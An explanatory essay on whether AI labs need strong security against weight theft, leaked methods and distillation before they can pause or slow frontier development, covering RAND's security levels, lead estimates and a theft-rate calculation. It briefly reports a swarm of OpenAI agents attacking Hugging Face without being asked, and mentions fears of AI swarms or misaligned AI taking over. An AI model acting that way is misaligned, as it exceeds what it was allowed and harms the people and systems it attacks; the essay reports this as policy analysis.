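# Lab security as a precondition for AI pauses and deliberate slowdowns

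## Pauses, leads and what a rival could steal

Lab security means protecting an AI developer's models and methods from theft, copying and leaks. It affects whether the leading company or country can stop or slow down for safety without being overtaken. A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead to test and correct its models before it builds stronger ones, but only while its competitors stay behind. A competitor that copies the leader's work catches up without doing the research.

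### Pausing, slowing and spending a lead

A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It would have to cover the models companies keep for internal use, because otherwise a company could stop releasing new models but keep improving them in private. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary, government-ordered pause that includes these internal models.

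A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable models improve, short of a stop. For example, governments might limit how much computing power developers use or how much AI research they let AI systems do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer safety tests before a release as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing at the same rate during the tests.

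A lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to seven months. Spending the lead means using those months for safety work instead of further capability gains. This work includes research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

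A cyclist with a three-minute lead over the pack notices that her brake is loose. She could pause for two minutes to repair it, or slow down and keep riding. If she pauses, she will set off again with a one-minute lead, provided the pack does not speed up while she is stopped.

ChinaTalk also compares AI development to cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and keeps pace with less effort, which is called drafting. AI developers a few months behind the leader save effort in a similar way, by learning from what the leader has already shown to work. A leader that slows down may therefore slow its followers too. Theft of a finished model breaks that link, because the thief matches that model at once, however slow its own progress was.

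### Model weights, algorithmic secrets and outputs

Model weights are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until a model performs well, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, gives the standard account of why a thief would want them. The weights contain the results of everything the developer has spent on data, methods and computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Someone who holds a copy avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and a thief may be able to work out the architecture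 from the weights themselves. These prices are out of date, but the thief's advantage is that using a model costs far less than building one.

A thief can run a copied model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, train it further and, if it is good enough at AI research, use it to develop a successor. The developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. However, a stolen copy provides only the leader's current model, and the thief must still work out how to make the next one.

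Algorithmic secrets supply that know-how. They are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, such as a change to the training procedure that gets more out of the same chips, or the finding that a promising idea has failed. A rival that learns them must still pay for its own training run, but it gets more from every chip it owns, and the gain carries over to each later model.

Secrets of this kind are also harder to guard than weights. RAND left them out of its study but explained that architecture is hard to protect because it is a small piece of information that can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer". Many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their jobs. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full, so a company can keep them behind narrow interfaces and watch for large transfers. Theft is also hard to separate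 from ordinary exchange. ChinaTalk's list of the ways Chinese developers keep up includes spies who steal secrets, researchers who read blog posts, and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to the other model's weights. A rival sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It may need only customer accounts to do this, so securing the weights does little to stop it. Distillation gives the rival a cheaper way to build a model somewhat like the original. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow. He estimated that it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level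 with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*).

Anthropic sells access to the kind of model that distillers copy, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to stress the danger. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was poorly understood, and RAND counted distillation among those attacks. ChinaTalk adds that people use "distillation" loosely for very different practices, so claims about how much it has helped a rival may not all refer to the same practice.

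### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a scale from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. These range from flaws in outdated software to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the great majority of them in the real world. RAND then sorted attacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, with each class able to do whatever the class below it can. A security level is the protection a developer needs against the matching class.

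- SL1 is protection against amateurs.
- SL2 is for attackers who are more capable than amateurs but fall short of organised crime.
- SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates and for insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or secrets.
- SL4 is for attackers whom SL3 would not stop, up to but not including the best effort of a leading state.
- SL5 is for top-priority operations by the most capable states, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

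RAND's experts gave similar answers about what less capable attackers could do but disagreed about the most capable ones, so the upper part of the scale rests on weaker agreement than the lower part. They largely agreed that insiders posed a significant risk that deserved a great deal of effort.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, as SL5 requires, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and install. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with frontier developers and government partners, starts with buildings, hardware and other items that developers must plan years ahead, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. Developers do not publish which security level they have reached, but a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI,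 guessed that most frontier labs were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

The scale grades only the protection of weights, a limit that matters for any slowdown. A developer could reach a high level on it and still have a departing employee take its unpublished methods.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Public calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, and in the summer of 2026 the idea gained support inside the companies that would have to pause. By then the American government had begun to affect releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

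On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

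Prominent figures signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* included supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Support was uneven, though. The blogger thezvi reproduced a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that showed 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three workforces as estimated from LinkedIn. He noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

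The letter mentions security only once, listing "develop security measures" among the reasons society might want to buy time, alongside addressing emerging risks and strengthening oversight. It does not mention stolen weights, leaked methods or distillation, and it is not clear that the phrase refers to theft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi quotes at length, took it to mean measures for containing the AI systems themselves, which he thought would be futile against machines that improve themselves. On either reading, the signatories presented security as work to do with the time gained, not as something a developer needs before it can safely take that time.

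Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its training.

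Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
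3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought researchers could learn this from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In a sequel dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

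According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei holds that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He backs chip export restrictions, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, which would protect the lead that a slowdown would draw on. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he also accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow AI development on their own.

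President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. According to Kumari, he opposes any slowing because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, made the same point when he said that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

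## The argument that a lead must be secure before it can be spent

Amodei and Sacks disagree about whether the United States can afford to use up part of its lead. A separate argument holds that a leader with poor security has little lead to use, because a rival can take it away at any moment. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Making the most capable models safe takes time that a developer racing at full speed does not have.
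2. The developer gets that time from its lead over rivals.
3. A rival that steals the developer's models or methods can erase the lead.
4. Developers cannot at present stop the thieves who matter, chiefly the intelligence services of leading states.
5. Therefore a leader without better security must keep racing or let a rival overtake it.

Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true. For example, someone might accept that Chinese spies could copy an American model but doubt that the copy would let China catch up, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

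### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027. Such systems could do AI research and improve very quickly, which he called an intelligence explosion. He most feared the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights just before this explosion, because China could then start its own, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. China might skip safety precautions to win, and the United States would have to race as well to avoid Chinese dominance.

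Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one to two months would leave none. With the longer lead, a developer could spend an extra six months on alignment research in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or have its AI systems work on defences against new weapons. He also wrote, in the section of Situational Awareness titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a healthy lead lets a country "cash in" parts of it for safety.

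He also thought that companies had to secure their algorithmic secrets years before their weights. Stolen weights would matter most once models could do AI research, but the companies were already working out how to build those models. He estimated that the secrets would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China. He predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months and China could match American capabilities. That period ended in mid-2026, and ChinaTalk estimated that year that Chinese companies were still six to seven months behind. The gap could mean that the secrets stayed safe, or that China obtained them but lacked the chips to use them.

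The blog AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, argued that if rivals can immediately steal AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research, the developer cannot put much priority on safety without losing the race. It was referring to systems that would help a company as much as making its employees ten times faster. It estimated that these would speed up overall AI progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. Like Aschenbrenner, the blog did not think developers needed the strongest security yet. For both, the argument becomes urgent when models can do much of the work of AI research, a stage that the employees' letter of July 2026 described as close.

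By 2026 the argument was appearing in policy proposals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, answered the employees' letter with 23 recommendations, several of them meant to lengthen the American lead. With a longer lead, companies could move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security work. IFP estimated that the United States has about ten times China's computing power for AI and therefore a lead of about eight months. It expected tighter export controls and measures against distillation to extend that lead. It recommended protecting weights for a different reason, to stop China from quickly erasing whatever lead exists.

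*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan for a responsible AI company, including how it might spend its lead. The roadmap deals mainly with Plan C, one of several plans that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2025 for different levels of willingness to act on the risk. In Plan C, a company willing to slow down for several months is 1 to 12 months ahead of its American or foreign competitors. It pauses once its models can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work. The pause uses most of the lead, but the company saves some because it later hands the management of AI development over to its AI systems, which also need time to proceed safely.

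In Plan C, the company has little government help. Ideally, it would use AI labour to win more government support, for example by developing technology to verify international agreements, so that it could move to Plan A or B. In Plan D, the company may keep training stronger models whatever its safety team thinks. A secure lead would then do little for safety, because nobody in charge wants to use it to slow down.

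### What would defeat each premise

The argument assumes that safety research needs extra time. A pause would add little if alignment methods kept working as models grew stronger, or if AI systems sped up safety research as much as everything else. It would also add little if the problem were so hard that a few months made no difference. The Plan C roadmap comes close to this last possibility, since it calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. It still recommends the pause, with the expectation that the extra time would reduce the danger.

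They also recommend pausing late by default, because more capable models can do more safety work in a month and researchers can learn more by studying them. If that is correct, the last months of a lead are worth much more than the earlier ones, and a theft that cuts them short would do more harm than the number of months lost suggests.

Time could also come from a general slowdown in AI research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. No developer has a lead that long, so the time would have to come from such a slowdown. If the main competitors reliably agreed to one, a developer would not have to rely on its own lead, as the argument assumes. IFP wants the US government and industry to build technology for checking such agreements, and to use the existing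 AI dialogue with China to prepare for them.

Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also believe that a lag of months could become permanent. Either side could break out of the treaty by starting an intelligence explosion, and each would fear that the other was about to do so. He was writing in 2024, before governments had much experience of dangerous models. Better verification would weaken his objection but not remove it, since a country that detects a violation still needs time to respond.

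A company could even find time for safety work after losing its lead. The roadmap describes a leading company that stops improving its models, lets competitors overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety methods that it then gives to whoever is ahead. This would work only if the new leader used the methods, which the roadmap says is doubtful. It also says that chief executives would probably reject the idea.

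The premise that theft erases a lead would be false if a rival stole a frontier model and remained far behind because it lacked chips or could not work out how to build the next model. Aschenbrenner accepted that this was true of the models of 2024, and that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would not have helped China much. He expected an automated AI researcher to be different because it could help the thief find the recipe. Even then, a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer copies of the researcher and test far fewer of its ideas. It would match the leader's best model on the day of the theft but would probably improve on it more slowly.

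Some people conclude from this that the United States can let its models leak and stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner answered that China might build power plants and data centres more quickly than the United States and might take fewer precautions. Those claims are uncertain, but he also argued, without relying on them, that a leader that has to move at full speed to stay ahead of a thief has no time left for safety, even if it wins. Speed can therefore protect the leader's position without protecting its ability to pause.

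The premise about thieves is the most likely to change with time, because it describes present security. It would be false if a developer reached SL5, RAND's highest security level, and independent attackers confirmed it in realistic tests. Aschenbrenner thought companies could not get there alone. He cited a single unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after a private company's crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance below 10% would require something close to a government project.

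However, the premise also depends on how hard attackers try. Aschenbrenner conceded that American companies only had to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making, and he believed China did not yet treat AGI as a top priority. A company with moderate security might therefore prevent the theft of its models for some time.

Building stronger security also takes longer than the leads under discussion. AI Lab Watch's impression from conversations with security specialists was that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. IFP puts the American lead at eight months. A leading company that began the work only when it wanted to pause would lose its lead well before it finished. The work would also slow the company's research, using up part of the lead it wanted for safety. AI Lab Watch therefore suggested that companies prepare in advance to switch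 to SL5 quickly, starting with the tasks that AI is least likely to speed up.

Finally, the conclusion might not follow even if all four premises are true. A leader that pauses loses its lead only if a rival can advance beyond what that rival has stolen. The roadmap considers a case in which China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, and calls an early slowdown in that case "basically free", which would make poor security a reason to slow down.

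### Why a pause changes the value of theft

A stolen model stays competitive for longer if the leading lab pauses. While the leader keeps training better models, a copy stolen a year ago is a year out of date unless the thief has improved it or stolen again. During a pause, the leader's best model doesn't change, so even an unimproved copy matches it until the pause ends. The thief also has more time to get the copy working, and any improvement it makes puts it ahead of the leader.

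The difference can be large. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model and then improves it at half the leader's normal speed, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips. Progress can be measured in months of work at the leader's normal speed.

- If the leader keeps racing, it makes six months of progress in the next six months and the rival makes three. The leader is three months ahead again.
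- If the leader pauses, it makes no progress and the rival makes three months' worth. The rival is now three months ahead.
- If the leader slows to half speed, both make three months of progress and they stay level.

After a theft, a racing leader can rebuild part of its lead because it is faster than the thief, but a pausing leader gives up that advantage. The pausing leader can slow down only to the thief's speed without falling behind. If the thief cannot improve the stolen model at all, the leader can stop completely and the two remain level.

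A leader with poor security is also at risk while racing, because an intruder with lasting access to its systems could copy each new model as it appeared and so keep up. Pausing rather than racing makes the most difference when a thief gets in once and then loses access. The stolen model would soon fall behind in a race, but it may stay current for the whole of a pause.

Stolen training methods can also keep their value longer during a pause. During a race, the leader keeps finding better methods, so an old secret loses some of its value. If the leader stops looking for new methods during a pause, a thief who stole its latest ones still has the best known. A company that pauses training but continues research on methods would still be producing secrets worth stealing.

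### How much of a pause theft would leave

A calculation with invented numbers shows how security and the length of a lead interact. Let L be the lead in months, and suppose the leader intends to pause for all of it. Let h be the monthly theft rate, which is constant until the first successful theft. A rate of 0.10 means a slightly under 10% chance of a first theft in a given month, if none has happened before. If a theft occurs, the pause ends at once because the leader has to start racing again.

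The chance that no theft has happened after t months is e^(−ht), where e is a constant of about 2.718. Adding up this chance over every moment from the start of the pause to month L gives the average length of the pause:

expected usable pause = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The table gives the results for three theft rates and three leads. Eight months is IFP's estimate of the present American lead, and 24 months is close to what IFP thinks the best policies might achieve. The theft rates are illustrative and do not come from evidence about any company.

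| Monthly theft rate | Chance of theft within 12 months | Usable pause, 8-month lead | Usable pause, 12-month lead | Usable pause, 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 21% | 7.4 months | 10.7 months | 19.1 months |
| 0.10 | 70% | 5.5 months | 7.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 0.30 | 97% | 3.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |

With a 12-month lead, a leader loses on average little more than a month at the lowest rate and almost nine months at the highest. Poor security also reduces the benefit of a longer lead. At a rate of 0.02, extending the lead from 8 months to 24 adds nearly 12 months of usable pause. At 0.30, the same extension adds about nine days, because a thief will almost certainly have succeeded before the extra months begin. The expected pause can never exceed 1/h, which is 3.3 months at that rate. Export controls that slow China down would therefore do much more for a pause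 if the United States also protected its models.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction.

The theft rate would probably not stay constant. It might rise if a pause attracted more attackers, or fall if the developer used the time to improve its security. The formula also assumes that nobody has stolen the model before the pause begins. If someone has, the developer starts the pause with no lead.

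A theft might not end the pause. The thief might lack the chips to improve the model, or might want it only for spying or for sale, and the leader could then safely keep pausing for some time. The leader might also fail to notice the theft and keep pausing while the thief moved ahead. In that case the pause would last longer than the formula predicts, but the leader would be behind when it ended.

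Even without a single large theft, departing employees, distillation and published research can bring a rival closer month by month, and the formula omits this gradual loss. It also includes the whole lead as usable time, while the company in Plan C keeps some of it for later. L has to be the lead over the nearest competitor that will not slow down. For an American company, that competitor may be another American company, which might catch up without stealing anything.

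The main limitation of the average pause length is that it gives equal weight to every month, while some safety work may be worth little until it is finished. A developer that needs six uninterrupted months should look at its chance of getting them. If its lead is at least six months, that chance is 89% at a theft rate of 0.02, 55% at 0.10 and 17% at 0.30. At the highest rate, the average pause is still about three months, but a six-month project would usually fail.

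### A strong claim and a weak claim

The argument can lead to the strong claim that a pause is useless without security or the weak claim that less security means a shorter pause, and the two are easy to confuse.

Aschenbrenner came close to the strong claim, writing that almost nothing else done for AI safety or national competition would matter if companies did not soon fix their security. AI Lab Watch was more cautious. It called companies' planned security for powerful AI very inadequate, but wrote only that a developer with easily stolen models could not prioritise safety "much", and that a good outcome was easier to imagine if such models did not spread immediately.

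The four premises support the weak claim. Even at a theft rate of 0.30, the illustrative leader with a 12-month lead gets about three months on average, which researchers could put to some use. The strong claim requires two more assumptions. The first is that theft would come almost immediately, or that safety work needs a long uninterrupted period to be useful at all. The second is that the thief could quickly build on what it took.

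Aschenbrenner had some support for the idea of immediate theft in a quote from the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had fully penetrated American AI companies and was downloading their research and code every night. If China were also taking weights, a pausing leader would have no lead over it from the first day. But Andreessen was stating an assumption, and Aschenbrenner's evidence was mostly what intelligence services had done to other targets, plus the case of a Google employee accused of stealing AI code. This evidence makes a successful theft plausible but doesn't show how soon one would happen.

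The weak and strong claims have different implications for a developer that can improve its security but cannot reach SL5. In the illustration, reducing the theft rate from 0.30 to 0.10 raises the expected pause from 3.2 months to 7.0, even though a theft within the year remains more likely than not. If the weak claim is right, that improvement is well worth making, and the developer could reasonably pause before its security is complete. If the strong claim is right, the developer should not pause until it can keep out the most capable states.

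## How rivals keep up and what theft would add

The strong claim assumes that theft would quickly destroy a lead. Testing that assumption requires estimating the lead and explaining how rivals stay close today, because a rival that already keeps up by other means would gain less from theft.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most thorough measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

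Epoch's data stop in December 2025, but most later estimates are close to its average. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claimed that its Kimi K3 model matched the best American models, but in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

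Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index suggested China had largely erased the American advantage in quality, while Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Others told Axios that better test scores do not show that China has solved its shortage of computing power.

Release dates also understate the American lead. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models inside the company for months, and there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A thief with access to the company's systems would not have to wait for a model's release, as a distiller does.

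### How long China would need to catch up

These estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader planning a pause needs to know how long the follower would take to catch up after the leader stops. The follower might take longer than the leader did to cover the same ground, because it would have fewer new advances to copy.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, and much from using methods that Americans discovered. These estimates imply that China alone would progress at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace.

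According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese companies rent abroad. The past relationship between computing power and capability suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. From the few available experiments on distillation, IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead.

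The arithmetic is simple if each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lead without distillation, in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)

Here R is the American advantage in computing power. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches IFP's figure. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates, in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

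The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, partly because estimates of the American advantage vary widely. IFP's reply to the employees' letter used a ratio of ten for the two countries as a whole and a lead of eight months, while AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* uses a ratio of five and a lead of three to six months. The 13 months and the AI Futures Project's year also measure different things. The 13 months is how far behind China would be if both countries kept working and China could not distil, while the year is how long China would need to match an American model that had stopped improving.

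Still, IFP's estimate leaves a gap of 6.5 months after distillation, close to the seven months Epoch measured. Chips and distillation can therefore account for China's current position without any stolen weights. The estimate is too rough to rule out that theft contributed, but theft could matter in a pause even if it hasn't been important so far.

### Distillation campaigns and the defences against them

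Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had exchanged about 16 million messages with Claude, its family of models, to collect training material. One of the companies, MiniMax, accounted for roughly 13 million of them. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said the activity involved 24,000 accounts and breached Anthropic's terms of service.

The campaigns then grew. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone collected 151 million of them in three months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. However, its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, explained that distillation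 cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Distillation saves a follower some of the most expensive work. American companies now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. A distiller can train on the resulting solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. However, it is easier to improve a small model by copying a much stronger one than it is for a company to reach the frontier this way.

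Other writers think people overrate distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agreed that material from frontier models helps a new model start learning to reason, but argued that it is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's account of how three Chinese developers had used Claude and judged the impact "very mixed". If these writers are right, China would slow down less after an American halt and would need less than a year to catch up. This would make a pause riskier even without theft.

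American companies have begun to restrict the data that distillers can collect. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. The company says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

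These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding ability, because the customer still sees the code and many of the model's actions, such as editing files and running tests. A rival can check the code by running it and train on what works. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from American models in coding, and coding is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

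The new defences could show who is right about distillation, since Chinese progress should slow if distillation matters as much as IFP thinks. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow from 3–6 months to as many as 9. But the United States had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed its models because it could get fewer chips. It will be difficult to tell whether the defences or the chip rules had the larger effect.

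### What a pause does to each channel

Distillation would continue for a while after the leader paused, because the leader's existing models would still be on sale. In the simplest pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. A rival could keep distilling those models until it had learned most of what it could from them, but it would then have no stronger American model to learn from.

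Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have reached a similar view of distillation, and he banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. A second report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. His decision also suggests that followers might adapt to a pause by doing more of their own research once copying helps them less. If they did this well, the AI Futures Project's figure of one year could be too long.

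Methods can spread without a leak, because rivals may work them out once they see that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A leader that stopped its research would produce no new methods to copy, but rivals could spend months learning its existing ones.

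A pause that covered only training would stop less of this flow, and some safety rules could add to it. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of a minimum amount of safety research, so that they would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work. The proposal exempts some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but rivals could read the rest.

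Followers also save money by buying late. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Sellers often offer the same products more widely and cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk imagines two identical companies, one of which waits, pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. In a pause, rivals could still buy what the leader had already bought, perhaps at falling prices, but the leader would no longer pay for the next generation of datasets and environments.

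Stolen weights would give the rival everything in the leader's best model, including any skills that distillation had failed to transfer. They also would not go out of date during the pause. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, China would catch up after a 12-month American halt without stealing anything. If it stole the best American model on the first day and then improved it at a third to two-thirds of the normal American pace, it would end the year four to eight months ahead.

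This example assumes that the thief can build on the stolen model as easily as on one of its own. The thief would probably lose some time getting unfamiliar software to work, although a stolen model that was good at AI research could also speed up the thief's work.

### Slowing the inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk applied the same reasoning to an American slowdown that China did not join, and examined two scenarios. In the first, the United States restricts what companies use to build models, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States would lose a considerable part of its lead but would probably stay ahead.

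One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the share suggests. On IFP's figures, halving American computing power would eventually reduce the lead without distillation from 13 months to 9.75, and cutting it to a quarter would reduce the lead to 6.5. Chinese companies would also have weaker American models to learn from. The conclusion depends on how strict the limit is, because cutting American computing power to a sixteenth would eliminate the lead.

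In the second scenario, companies delay releases for longer safety tests but don't slow their internal work. Suppose that following closely behind American companies is worth about six months of progress to China. If those companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk concluded that delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. The United States could combine delays with limits on computing power.

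The result of the second scenario depends heavily on security. A longer delay before release keeps the newest model away from distillers, but a thief who gets inside could still take it. If a company held its models back for six months longer, a thief could steal six more months of unreleased progress, so theft would give a rival a larger advantage over distillation than it does now.

MTS Live's *America First* also argued that an American slowdown might slow both countries and make a treaty unnecessary. It described this as speculation and called for measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. That measurement would help settle how long a pause could last without theft, but not how long it could last after a theft, because a rival with the leader's best model no longer needs to learn from its public ones.

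### What a thief with few chips could do

The main objection to worrying about theft is that a shortage of chips would limit how many copies of a stolen AI researcher the thief could run and how many of their ideas it could test. According to IFP's figures, Chinese companies have about a sixteenth of the top American companies' computing power for such work. ChinaTalk cites the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to discover better methods faster than companies with more.

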